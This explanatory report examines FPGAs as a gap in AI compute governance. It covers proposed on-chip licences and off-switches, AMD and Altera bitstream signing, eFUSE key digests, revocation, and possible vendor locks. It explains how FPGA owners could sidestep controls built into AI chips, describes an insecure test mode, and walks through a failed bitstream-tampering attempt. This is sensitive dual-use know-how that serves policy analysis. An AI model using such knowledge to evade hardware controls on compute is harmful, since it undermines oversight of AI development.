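# Vendor-signed FPGA configuration and cloud design screening as tools of compute governance

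## What an FPGA is and why it escapes controls built into AI chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner sets its digital circuit after manufacture by loading a file. Most chips leave the factory with their circuits fixed. A graphics processor (GPU) can run any number of programs, but its adders, memories and wires stay where the manufacturer put them. Loading a new file into an FPGA changes the circuit itself, so the same device can filter radio signals one day and run a neural network the next. Xilinx, now part of AMD, created the first commercially successful FPGA in 1985, according to *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023). Mobile base stations, network switches and data centres use FPGAs today. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (2025), an Atlantic Council policy report on the FPGA supply chain, also lists the Javelin anti-tank missile,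 the F-35 fighter and Volvo's EX90 car as products that use them.

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it runs on. It is appealing because advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of companies, so a government can count, track or withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Some researchers want to go further and build controls into the chips themselves. FPGAs fit badly into that plan because of how they work.

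### Inside the device

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that acts as a logic function. A table with K inputs holds 2^K bits, one for each combination of inputs, and the inputs select which bit appears at the output. A four-input table holds 16 bits, and by choosing them a designer can get any of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs. A register next to the table holds one bit from one clock tick to the next. A large FPGA has over a million lookup tables. A dense grid of ready-made wires with programmable switches runs between them, and a stored bit opens or closes each switch.

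Building everything from lookup tables wastes chip area and speed. Boutros and Betz cite measurements in which circuits made only of programmable logic took up on average 35 times the area of the same circuits in a purpose-built chip and ran four times slower. Manufacturers therefore add fixed blocks for common jobs: arithmetic blocks that multiply and add, memory, network transceivers, and sometimes whole processors. Designs that use these blocks heavily take up only about nine times the area. The arithmetic blocks matter here because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying and adding.

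The bits that set the tables and switches are usually stored in memory that goes blank when the power goes off. A device with this kind of memory must reload its configuration file at every start, so the file can be checked each time.

### One small circuit, from source code to bitstream

A voter circuit outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1, and stores the output in a register. Engineers use voters like this where three copies of a system have to agree.

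The designer begins with source code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. In this example, a single line sets the output at each clock tick to (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c). Design software then translates the line into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Because the expression has only three inputs, the software can fit it into one lookup table instead of using three AND gates and an OR gate. The table's contents, for inputs from 000 to 111, are 00010111. The netlist then consists of that table, a register wired to its output, and the connections to the pins.

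So far the circuit has no position on the chip. Placement assigns the table and the register to particular sites, and routing picks the wires and switches that connect them. AMD's design checkpoint format stores a netlist, with or without placement and routing. The last step produces the bitstream, the file that configures the device. It contains the eight bits of the truth table, at the address of the chosen site, and the settings of the register and every switch on the route.

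A design is much easier to inspect as a netlist than as a bitstream. An engineer who sees 00010111 in the netlist can recognise the voter at once. In the bitstream, the same eight bits sit among millions of others, without names or a list of connections, and manufacturers generally do not publish the full map from bits to circuitry.

### Hashes, signatures and eFUSEs

A chip can check where a file came from without analyzing the circuit it describes. The check starts with a hash, a short fixed-length string computed from the file. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

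A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made for that file with that private key, but cannot make new signatures. To check a signature, the chip therefore needs a trustworthy copy of the public key but no secret.

Manufacturers store the trustworthy copy of the public key in eFUSEs, bits on the chip that can be changed only once. Public keys are long and fuses take up space, so the chip may store only the key's hash, called the key digest. The full key then comes with the file. The chip hashes it, compares the result with the digest in the fuses, and uses the key to check the signature only if they match. Whoever burns the digest into the fuses decides whose files the device will load. On AMD's FPGAs, that is normally the customer who builds the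 device into a product. A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved the file, but it does not show what the circuit does.

### The controls proposed for AI chips

An on-chip control is a feature built into a chip to report or restrict its use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes operating licences a central part of its proposal. Each high-performance data-centre AI chip would carry a hardened security module that stopped the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the chip held a current one from the manufacturer or a regulator. If a chip was found in a country where it was not allowed, the issuer could refuse to renew its licence. Intel already sells similar licences commercially through Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock functions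 of a chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing safeguards against cheating by a chip's owner. Each licence names the one device it works on and carries a serial number that must be higher than the last one, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. A meter counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory transfers, and the chip slows down or stops when the licensed amount runs out.

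The same report describes how to check a chip's location. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as grounds for suspicion.

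Limits on interconnection are meant to restrict the size of a cluster, because training a large model takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. The manufacturer could bind chips into a fixed pod with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. Or each chip could authenticate its neighbours and connect to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator could raise or lower. Better training methods are making such limits less effective. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

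*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the design that addresses physical attack in the most detail. Thousands of small security blocks would be scattered through the chip, each guarding logic the chip needs to function, such as an adder or a data switch. Each block's usage allowance is zero at power-on. The block generates a random number, and a licence signed for exactly that number raises the allowance. Every operation lowers the allowance, and the guarded logic halts when it reaches zero. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without breaking the logic around them.

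In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues prefer a single guarantee processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All traffic to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce most of the rules above and accept new ones later.

Very few of the controls proposed for AI chips are ready to use. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. The rating was near-term for software location checks, "requires R&D" for hardware-enforced licences and off-switches, and speculative for on-chip limits on networking. CNAS estimated that its security module would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work. Some foundations exist, since the H100 has keys fused in at manufacture and starts only with signed firmware. But Nvidia built those features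 to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do little against an owner who has physical access to the chip.

### Why an FPGA falls outside them

All these controls depend on circuits fixed in silicon, which the owner cannot change. Petrie argues that bypassing the off-switch would take thousands of precise physical edits per chip, with equipment that only specialised laboratories have. In an accelerator design for an FPGA, the same security blocks would be lines in a source file. The owner could delete them, rerun the design software and load the result, but more likely would never include them.

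The owner does not have to be a chip company, either. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *an open hardware tpu on your desk* (2026) describes moving OpenTPU, a university group's simulation of Google's TPU (an AI accelerator), onto an inexpensive FPGA board. AI coding agents wrote most of the code under a person's direction. FPGAs can also do AI work at scale. Boutros and Betz describe Brainwave, a system Microsoft used to run deep-learning models on networked FPGAs across its data centres. How much this gap in controls matters depends on how much AI work the world's FPGAs could do compared with its AI chips.

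An FPGA also has some fixed silicon, including the circuitry that loads the bitstream, and a manufacturer could build a licence or location check into it. Such a control would act on the whole device, so it could switch the FPGA off but could not easily detect whether it was configured as an accelerator or a base station. The meters that O'Gara and colleagues propose make sense on a GPU sold for AI, where heavy use of the arithmetic units usually means AI work. On an FPGA, filtering radio signals keeps the same arithmetic blocks just as busy. A designer who wanted to avoid a meter on those blocks could also build multipliers out of lookup tables, though these would take up more area and run more slowly.

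The governance literature has largely overlooked this problem. O'Gara and colleagues mention FPGAs as a test bed for anti-tamper methods if AI chip designers will not cooperate, and as reconfigurable fabric inside a protected chip, which would let designs vary from chip to chip or let the chip erase a sensitive circuit under attack. They do not discuss using FPGAs to evade controls, and they suggest exempting non-AI chips from monitoring. Neither Petrie's off-switch paper nor the published summary of the CNAS report mentions FPGAs. The CNAS summary considers only data-centre AI chips and consumer GPUs.

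Proposals for international agreements have much the same scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and sorts their policies into categories, none of which concerns reconfigurable chips. Only one of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes export controls on chips other than AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their own monitoring to AI accelerators, leaving out general-purpose chips that lack built-in security, and they give this narrow scope as one reason they expect monitoring to hold up.

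An Atlantic Council report criticizes chip policy for relying on assumptions about leading-edge chips that do not hold for FPGAs, which are more flexible and stay in use longer. However, the report focuses on the cost, availability and security of supply.

### Two places to stop a design

If the control cannot be built into the circuit, it has to act on the file that describes the circuit, and there are two natural places to do that.

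One place to apply a control is the device, when it loads a bitstream. Many FPGAs can already require a signature. Under a vendor lock, the device would load only designs that its manufacturer had authorised. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) list a similar proposal for AI chips called "workload approval", under which a verifier approves each workload in advance and the chip works only with a valid signature. They estimate that it is two to five years away. For FPGAs, the signature check is already an ordinary product feature, and the open questions are who holds the key and what that party knows about the design before signing it.

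Designs can also be checked in the cloud. When a customer rents an FPGA, the provider loads the design and can inspect it first. This is called design screening, and Amazon already does a form of it to protect its equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that providers could verify who their customers are and how much computing they use, and left checks on customers' code for the future. With rented FPGAs, at least on Amazon's service, the provider is better placed to check the design itself, because customers submit a design checkpoint that includes the netlist.

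Screening covers only the devices that a provider rents out, while a vendor lock would also work in privately owned machines. But a lock can't judge what a circuit does. To keep uncontrolled accelerators off its devices, a manufacturer would have to examine each design before signing it, or trust someone else to do so, and would then have the same difficulty recognising accelerators as the cloud provider.

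## How an FPGA checks a signature before it loads a design

A vendor lock would reuse the signature checks that AMD already builds into its FPGAs, so how those checks work largely determines what a lock could enforce. Some AMD devices, including the Zynq UltraScale+ and newer Versal families, combine programmable logic with ordinary processor cores on one chip. At startup, these devices load software as well as a bitstream. Others have no processor cores and load only a bitstream. Signature checking is optional, and the customer turns it on by burning eFUSEs.

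### Zynq UltraScale+, from power-on to bitstream

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the next before running it. A Zynq UltraScale+ device starts from a boot file stored outside the chip, for example in flash memory or on an SD card. This file usually contains several images, such as a small program called the first-stage loader, the bitstream and an operating system. Anyone who can get at the board can alter this file, so Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* assumes that even the public keys in it may be forgeries. The check therefore has to begin with the eFUSEs and the boot ROM (a program fixed in the silicon), which an attacker cannot rewrite.

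The customer creates a primary and a secondary key pair. The primary private key signs the secondary public key, and the secondary private key signs the images. The customer can then keep the primary private key locked away and bring it out only to approve a new secondary key.

Each signed image comes with an authentication certificate. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Authentication Certificates* (2025) describes a certificate of just under four kilobytes that contains both public keys, an ID number for the secondary key, and three signatures. The primary private key signs the hash of the secondary public key and its ID. The secondary private key signs the header of the boot file and, separately, the image together with the rest of the certificate. Because the image's signature also covers the keys and the ID, replacing any of them invalidates it.

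When the device powers on with its security fuses burned, it goes through these steps:

1. The boot ROM selects a primary key. The device has slots for two key digests, and a setting in the boot file indicates which one applies.
2. The boot ROM computes the SHA-3/384 hash of the primary public key in the boot file and compares it with the digest in the eFUSEs. SHA-3/384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. If the two values differ, the boot does not continue.
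3. The boot ROM uses the primary key to verify the signature on the secondary key and its ID. It then compares the ID with one stored in the eFUSEs.
4. The boot ROM uses the secondary key to verify the first-stage loader, and runs it.
5. The loader verifies the remaining images, including the bitstream, and configures the programmable logic.

The signatures use RSA-4096, in which the public key consists of a 4,096-bit number n and an exponent e. To sign an image, the holder of the private exponent d pads the image's hash to the length of n, which gives a number m, and computes the signature s = m^d mod n. The chip verifies the signature with a short calculation. It computes s^e mod n, which gives back m, and compares it with the hash it has calculated from the image.

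In the example system in Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design*, the boot ROM verifies only the first-stage loader, and the loader verifies the other six images, including the bitstream and Linux. So on this family, the bitstream is checked by software that the customer builds and signs. A customer who holds the keys could sign a different loader that skips the check. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Secure bitstream programming from Linux* explains that software can also load a signed bitstream while Linux is running. A manufacturer that wanted to control which bitstreams these devices load would also have to control the software that loads them.

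Bitstreams also need special handling because of their size. The first-stage loader fits in on-chip memory, so the boot ROM can copy it in, verify the copy and run that same copy. A bitstream is too large for this and has to stay in external memory while the loader checks it. AMD's *Bitstream Authentication Using External Memory* (2025) warns that an adversary may have access to that memory, and could therefore change the bitstream after the check.

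The signing tool deals with this by splitting the bitstream into 8 MB blocks, each with its own certificate. AMD's *Software* (2025), a chapter of the developer guide, describes how the loader reads every block twice. On the first pass, it reads the block in 56 KB chunks, stores a hash of each chunk inside the chip, and verifies the block's signature. On the second pass, it hashes each chunk again and sends it to the programmable logic only if the new hash matches the stored one. A full block has 147 chunks, whose hashes take up about 7 KB, so the chip needs very little on-chip memory to check a file of any length. If any stage fails, the loader resets the programmable logic and exits.

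### What Versal does differently

Versal uses the same chain of primary key, secondary key and image. According to AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026), fixed hardware first clears the control registers, puts the test ports into a secure state and hashes the boot ROM itself. If the hash differs from a reference copy stored on the device, by default the device records the error and continues until later software can decide what to do. A customer can burn eFUSEs so that a mismatch instead halts the boot at once and puts the device into a lockdown, which clears user data and keys from its volatile memory. The boot ROM then clears its working memory and, if the customer has enabled this test, checks the cryptographic engines on inputs with known answers.

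Next, the boot ROM verifies and starts the platform loader, which does the job of Zynq's first-stage loader. The platform loader verifies the other images, including the configuration of the programmable logic. According to Xilinx's *Versal Platform Loader and Manager*, the loader stays active for as long as the device runs and also carries out partial reconfiguration, so the program that checks designs at start-up also loads new ones later.

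Versal has three slots for primary key digests instead of two. The keys can be for RSA-4096 or for ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, on the standard curve P-384. AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021) says customers can mix the two types across the slots. A P-384 public key takes 96 bytes, while the modulus n alone takes 512 bytes in RSA-4096. Images that the platform loader checks can use a larger curve, P-521, but the platform loader itself can't because the boot ROM doesn't support that curve.

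The families also differ in what makes signatures compulsory. On Zynq UltraScale+, the customer must burn the key digest and then a separate set of fuses named RSA_EN. If the customer skips the second step, the device can ignore the digest. On Versal, burning any bit of any digest makes signatures compulsory, and the device can never go back to unsecured boot.

Customers can also have Versal check a set of images with fewer signatures, an option that AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025) dates to a 2024 software release. If the same secondary key signs the images and a header that lists them, the header can contain a table of their hashes. The platform loader verifies the header's signature once and then only compares each image's hash with the table.

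According to AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2* (2026), these two families keep the three slots and add hash-based signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, but hash-based signatures rely only on the strength of the hash function. This matters for a device that may stay in service for decades with a boot ROM that nobody can update.

The scheme is called LMS, for Leighton-Micali signatures. The signer generates many one-time keys and arranges their hashes in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left at the top. That hash is the core of the public key. Each signature uses up one of the one-time keys and includes the neighbouring hashes that the chip needs to recompute the path to the top. A tree of 20 levels provides about a million signatures, and an extension called HSS, which AMD also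 supports, stacks trees to provide more. If a signer used a one-time key twice, others could forge signatures, so the signer has to keep an exact record of the keys already used. RSA signers don't need such a record. Keeping one would be hardest for an organisation that signed designs for many customers.

### FPGAs without processor cores

On an UltraScale+ FPGA with no processor cores, fixed configuration circuitry checks the bitstream, rather than a loader program. Xilinx (2023) describes the procedure in an application note that also covers the older UltraScale generation. The bitstream comes with an RSA public key and a signature. The circuitry reads the file into the device, recovers the expected hash from the signature, and compares it with the hash of the data it read. The FPGA starts running the design only if the two hashes match. If they don't, the device locks its configuration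 interface or loads a fallback bitstream if the customer has set one up.

These devices use a single level of key, RSA-2048, and store its hash in one 384-bit register. The RSA_AUTH fuse requires a signature on every bitstream loaded through the external configuration ports. The customer cannot avoid the check by writing another loader, so in this respect the scheme suits a vendor lock better than Zynq's.

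Configuration can take up to three times as long with RSA authentication. RSA authentication also does not work with compressed bitstreams, partial reconfiguration or configuration over PCIe, the usual connection between a server and its add-in cards. A cloud provider that keeps its own circuitry running while it swaps customers' designs in and out therefore could not use this check for the swaps.

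AMD's devices can also authenticate a file through encryption alone. The customer encrypts the bitstream with a secret key and stores the same key in the device, whose decryption circuitry detects a change of even a single bit. This works well for a customer protecting its own product, but poorly for restricting what the device's owner can load, because anyone who learns the key can produce files that the device accepts. With signatures, the device stores nothing that would help its owner sign a file.

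AMD's newer Spartan UltraScale+ devices, which also lack processor cores, use the newer algorithms. AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header* (2026) lists LMS with HSS as the only signature option on the three smallest models, while the six larger ones can use ECDSA P-384 or LMS. Microchip's FPGAs encrypt and authenticate every bitstream, using a factory default key if the user sets none, according to Microchip's *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication*.

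### Revoking a key

If a private key leaks, the customer has to make its devices stop accepting signatures made with it. On Zynq UltraScale+, a fuse can mark a primary key's slot as invalid. There are two slots, so the customer can replace the primary key once.

Secondary keys are easier to replace. The eFUSEs hold a 32-bit ID, and the boot ROM accepts a secondary key only if the ID signed with it matches. To revoke the key, the customer burns a new ID and issues a new secondary key to match. A fuse can only change from 0 to 1, so each new ID must keep all the 1s of the old one. In an example from Xilinx, the ID changes from 0F to 1F in hexadecimal, which raises the number of 1s from four to five. If each change burns one fuse, the customer can revoke up to 32 secondary keys. Another method assigns one of 256 further fuses to each secondary key, so several keys can be valid at once and each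 can be revoked separately. The boot ROM does not support this method, so the first-stage loader's key still depends on the 32-bit ID.

Versal has 256 fuses for revoking secondary keys, enough for 255 revocations. A customer can also revoke two of the three primary keys, but AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) warns that the device will no longer start if the third is revoked. An UltraScale+ FPGA without processor cores has room for only one key hash, so there is no spare key to switch to.

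Revoking a key takes effect only when someone burns a fuse in each device, so a device that its owner keeps offline will accept a leaked key indefinitely. Unlike the licences that CNAS proposed for AI chips, the signatures don't expire, because the certificate on Zynq UltraScale+ has no field for an expiry date. To withdraw a single bitstream, the signer has to revoke the secondary key that signed it and re-sign every other design that used the same key. A signer that expected to withdraw designs could reduce this re-signing by spreading them over many secondary keys.

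### Verification without the eFUSEs

Zynq UltraScale+ has a test mode called boot header authentication. A setting in the boot file makes the boot ROM skip the comparison with the key digests in the eFUSEs and the checks on IDs and revoked keys. The boot ROM still verifies the signatures, but with whatever primary key the file contains. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a file that passes, so a successful check shows only that the file matches its own signature.

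The mode lets engineers test their signing process before they burn any fuses, and Xilinx describes it as not secure. Burning the RSA_EN fuses permanently disables it. Until then, a customer can build the loader to treat signed images as unsigned, although AMD's *Boot Time Security* (2025) says this option is off by default. A signed bitstream is therefore no evidence that the device running it enforces signatures, and an inspector would have to check the fuses.

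### One changed bit

Suppose a customer has signed a bitstream for a Zynq UltraScale+ device and burned the digest of the primary key and the RSA_EN fuses. The design contains the voter circuit described earlier, whose lookup table holds 00010111. An attacker with access to the board's flash memory changes the last bit, so the table holds 00010110. The voter would now output 0 when all three inputs are 1.

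If the attacker does not alter the signature, the loader detects the change when it hashes the 8 MB block that contains the table. The hash recovered from the signature is still that of the original block, so the two hashes do not match and the loader resets the programmable logic.

The attacker might then create a new secondary key pair, re-sign the altered block and put the new public key in the certificate. The block's signature is now valid under the new key, but the check fails one step earlier, at the signature on the secondary key. That signature was made for the old secondary key, and only the customer's primary private key can sign a replacement.

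So the attacker also creates a new primary key and uses it to sign the new secondary key. Every signature in the certificate is now correct, but the new primary key's hash doesn't match the one in the eFUSEs, so the check fails before it gets to any signature. To pass, the attacker would need another key with the stored 384-bit hash, which nobody has a practical way to find. Replacing the loader with one that performs no checks doesn't help, because the boot ROM makes the same comparison before it runs the loader.

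If the customer had not burned the fuses, the device would load the file with all-new keys in the test mode. The attacker would hardly need that file, since the device would also load an unsigned one.

These results depend on the hardware performing its checks correctly, and researchers have found flaws in how some FPGA families authenticate designs. According to SecurityWeek, one flaw affects 7-series and Virtex-6 devices, and the researchers say only new silicon can fix it. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) lists UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs as affected by another if they require signatures without also enforcing encryption. AMD's *Mitigation* (2024) recommends burning a further fuse on these devices to make encryption compulsory. A regulator relying on signatures would need to know each device's family and how its owner had set the fuses.

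### Who holds the keys and what a signature proves

Today the customer holds the keys. Xilinx recommends that customers generate their own keys for products in the field, and presents secure boot as a way to ensure that only the user's software and hardware designs run on the device. Customers can burn the fuses in their own factories or pay AMD or the distributor Avnet to do it.

Xilinx, the manufacturer, has no key that would override the customer's. Once a customer has burned the RSA_AUTH fuse on an UltraScale+ FPGA, even Xilinx's own test bitstreams no longer load, so the company does not accept such devices as returns.

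Whoever first burns a digest into a device's blank fuses gains control of the device, whether that is the customer, a criminal or the manufacturer. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* (2022) warns customers who don't use signatures that an adversary could take over the unused feature, lock them out of their own devices and demand a ransom.

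A valid signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the circuit does. The checks are the same for a radio filter and an AI accelerator because the only part of the process that depends on the design is its hash. The signer may not know what the circuit does either, since the private key operates only on the 384-bit hash and its holder can sign a design without receiving it. If the customer encrypts the bitstream, the chip verifies the signature before decrypting, so the signature covers data that a signer without the encryption key cannot read. A manufacturer that examined the customer's netlist before signing would still have to confirm that the bitstream came from that netlist.

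## What it would take to make the manufacturer the signer

AMD's signature checks work the same way no matter who holds the private key. A manufacturer could turn them into a vendor lock by burning its own key digest into the eFUSEs, as long as nobody else had burned one first. In 2022, AMD warned that Versal, Zynq UltraScale+, UltraScale and UltraScale+ devices were open to a ransom attack that also relies on blank eFUSEs.

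A manufacturer that wanted a lock would have to burn its own digest into the fuses at the factory. If devices shipped blank, a customer could burn in its own digest on the first day, and the manufacturer could never remove it.

### Four ways to divide the signing

The manufacturer would also have to decide how much of the signing to do itself. It could sign every design, share the job with the customer, approve customers instead of designs, or sign only the program that loads the designs.

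| Arrangement | What the manufacturer sees | What it can revoke | What happens to an offline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer signs every design | The netlist if it asks for one, otherwise only a hash | A secondary key, and with it every design signed with that key | Keeps running designs already signed, but needs a new signature for each new one |
| Manufacturer and customer both sign | The same | Its own key; the customer can separately revoke the customer's key | The same, but a new design needs both signatures |
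| Manufacturer certifies customers' keys | The customer's identity and public key | A customer's key, and with it all of that customer's designs | Accepts the customer's new designs even after revocation |
| Manufacturer signs a loader that enforces a rule | Nothing, unless the rule requires reports | A licence, by not renewing it | Stops when the licence runs out |

Requiring the manufacturer's signature on every design would need no new silicon on AMD's current families. The factory would burn in a digest of the manufacturer's key and any fuse that makes signatures compulsory, then block customers from using the other key slots. Marking those slots invalid would be simplest, but it would leave no replacement if the primary key leaked. Xilinx advises customers to put valid digests in both slots of a Zynq UltraScale+ device, and a manufacturer could do the same with two keys of its own. Customers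 would still need to burn in their own encryption keys, and the factory could leave those fuses writable because Xilinx (2021) lists a separate write lock for them.

If the manufacturer signed hashes without looking at the designs, the lock would control who gets signatures but not what circuits they load. To control the circuits, the manufacturer would have to take the customer's netlist, examine it, generate the bitstream itself and sign the result. Because the manufacturer would generate the bitstream from the netlist it examined, a customer could not submit one circuit for review and another for signing.

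A lock that used only the manufacturer's key would weaken the protection customers have now. Any design signed for one customer would also load on every other customer's devices of the same type, including a malicious design that had passed a review meant to find AI accelerators. Joint signing solves this by also requiring the signature of the customer whose product contains the device.

Current devices don't check designs this way. AMD's certificates contain a single chain of keys. Altera, the other large FPGA maker, allows up to four chains on its Stratix 10 devices, but only one has to be valid (Intel, 2019, published when Intel owned Altera). On Zynq and Versal, a loader signed by the manufacturer could check a second signature in software, but AMD's FPGAs without processor cores would need new silicon.

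The manufacturer could certify customers' keys using AMD's existing format, in which the primary key only approves secondary keys. It would sign each licensed customer's secondary key, and the customer would then sign its own designs without showing them to anyone. A licensed customer could sign a design for an AI accelerator as easily as one for a radio filter, so this would control who can use the devices but not what they build with them.

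Revocation would be awkward, because AMD provided only enough fuses for one customer to replace its own keys occasionally. Even on Versal, a manufacturer with thousands of licensed customers would have to assign the same fuse to many of them, so revoking one customer's key would also revoke the others'. The manufacturer could avoid this for large customers by burning a different primary digest into the devices each one orders, but it couldn't do so for devices that distributors sell from stock.

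With a signed loader, the manufacturer's digest allows only the manufacturer's loader to start. The loader could check designs against the customer's own key and also require a current licence before configuring the programmable logic. An expiring licence is the only one of these controls that eventually stops an offline device, but the loader must reliably detect when the licence has expired. Because the owner controls the power supply and any clock on the board, the device would need a counter that the owner cannot reset, or a fresh licence at every start, as in Petrie's off-switch for AI chips.

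The loader could also report what it loads instead of blocking anything. Altera's devices can already send signed measurements of their configuration to an outside verifier, according to the *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (Altera, 2025). The verifier compares the measurements with known values, so it can identify designs it has on file but cannot determine what an unfamiliar one does.

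A manufacturer could probably introduce certification sooner than the other arrangements. Certification would help a regulator keep devices away from particular buyers, but keeping accelerators off the devices would require the manufacturer to examine each design.

### Covering later images and partial reconfiguration

On Zynq UltraScale+, the manufacturer's signature on the first loader would achieve little by itself, because software has to check everything loaded after it. Xilinx leaves these checks to the loader or to U-Boot, a program that starts the operating system. If a signed loader started unsigned software, that software could configure the programmable logic with any design. The loader would have to refuse unsigned images, and so would every later program that can reach the configuration circuitry, including Linux, which customers can modify.

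Partial reconfiguration is another way around the lock. An owner could start a device with an approved network interface that has an empty region, then fill that region with an unreviewed accelerator. To prevent this, the device has to check partial bitstreams too.

Altera's newer devices can require signatures on partial configuration files. A Stratix 10 device with authentication first loads a signed base design, then signed files for the reconfigurable regions (Intel, 2023). On Agilex 7, once the owner has turned authentication on, every partial file needs a signature, including files for regions nested inside other regions, according to Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Multi-Authority Support*.

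Agilex 7 also lets two parties share a device. The device owner signs the base design and a certificate that authorises a second party's key, and the second party can then sign designs for the reconfigurable regions. A manufacturer that took the owner's role could give this certificate only to licensed customers. But each customer could then sign any design that fitted the region.

AMD's chip families differ in how a signing rule would affect partial reconfiguration. A rule built into Versal's platform loader could cover partial reconfiguration as well as start-up. On UltraScale+ FPGAs without processor cores, users would lose partial reconfiguration under a lock based on RSA authentication. Because the compulsory check on these devices covers only the external ports, a reviewer would also have to look for designs that rewrite the circuit from inside the chip.

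AMD describes protection after start-up as a responsibility it shares with its customers. That makes sense when customers are protecting their own products, but under a vendor lock the customer may be trying to bypass the protection.

### Altera's signature on every bitstream

Altera's Stratix 10 and Agilex devices already require a file signed by the manufacturer to start. Each contains a Secure Device Manager, a small processor system that configures the chip and enforces its security settings. Altera writes and signs the manager's firmware, and its design software adds the firmware to each bitstream. The device always checks this signature, but signing the customer's design is optional, as Intel's *AN 886* (2023) notes for Agilex 7.

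Owners can add their own signature to the firmware. According to Intel's *AN 933* (2020), a Stratix 10 device whose owner has burned the co-signing fuse runs the firmware only if both signatures are valid. The owner can then test a new version before allowing it on its devices.

The owner also decides when a device stops accepting old firmware. The manufacturer's keys and the owner's have separate cancellation fuses, but the owner signs the certificate that cancels a key of either kind (Intel, 2023). When Altera disclosed flaws in the Stratix 10 firmware that someone with physical access could exploit, it recommended installing version 20.2 or later of its design software and updating the firmware. Customers did not have to recompile their designs, because the software adds the firmware when it converts a finished design into a programming file.

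Altera could probably build a vendor lock on this system. Its firmware checks the signatures on designs, so a new version could also require Altera's signature. Owners could avoid this requirement by keeping the old firmware, unless the factory had already burned the fuses that cancel the old version, so a lock introduced this way would work mainly on new devices.

Withdrawing a design would also be easier on Agilex 7 than on AMD's families. Agilex 7 has four counters, each running from 0 to 63, that let a signer withdraw a design without cancelling its key (Intel, 2023). The signer assigns each design a value on one of the counters, and raising that counter makes the device refuse designs with lower values. With four counters, many designs would have to share one.

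The mandatory signature has done little to restrict Altera's customers, because they can still load any design they like. It covers only firmware that Altera wrote and releases in a limited number of versions. A manufacturer that signed customers' designs would be approving a much larger volume of work that it did not write.

### AMD processors tied to one computer maker

Platform Secure Boot, a lock on AMD's EPYC server processors, has affected owners much more. A small security processor built into the chip checks the computer maker's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD ships the chips unlocked. When one first runs on a motherboard that has the feature turned on, its fuses permanently record the computer maker's signing key. From then on, the chip works only on motherboards whose firmware is signed with the same key.

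The hardware site ServeTheHome came across the lock in 2018, when an EPYC processor it had tried in a Dell server no longer worked in its other test machines. Lenovo later used the feature in its servers and workstations. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* describes a buyer of several ThinkStation P620 workstations who learned about the lock only after buying them. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* reports that Lenovo then extended it to desktop computers.

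AMD and Dell presented the lock as protection against malware hidden in the firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* also mentions protection against theft, since a stolen processor would be hard to use in another maker's machine.

The lock causes most trouble when someone resells the processor. Servers from large data centres often don't suit other buyers, so recyclers remove the processors and memory and sell them separately. A locked processor looks the same as an unlocked one, and nobody routinely records which machine a processor came from. In a statement to ServeTheHome for *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, Dell acknowledged the trade-off but said that few customers dispose of old equipment this way and that it preferred to err on the side of security. The article predicts more electronic waste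 as a result.

HPE, another server maker, told ServeTheHome that it used the feature, then corrected this to say it did not. It instead burns its key into a management chip on its motherboards. The chip checks the firmware, and the processor can still be moved to another machine. This approach avoids the resale problem, but it would not work well as a vendor lock on FPGAs, because an owner could move the FPGA to a board without the check.

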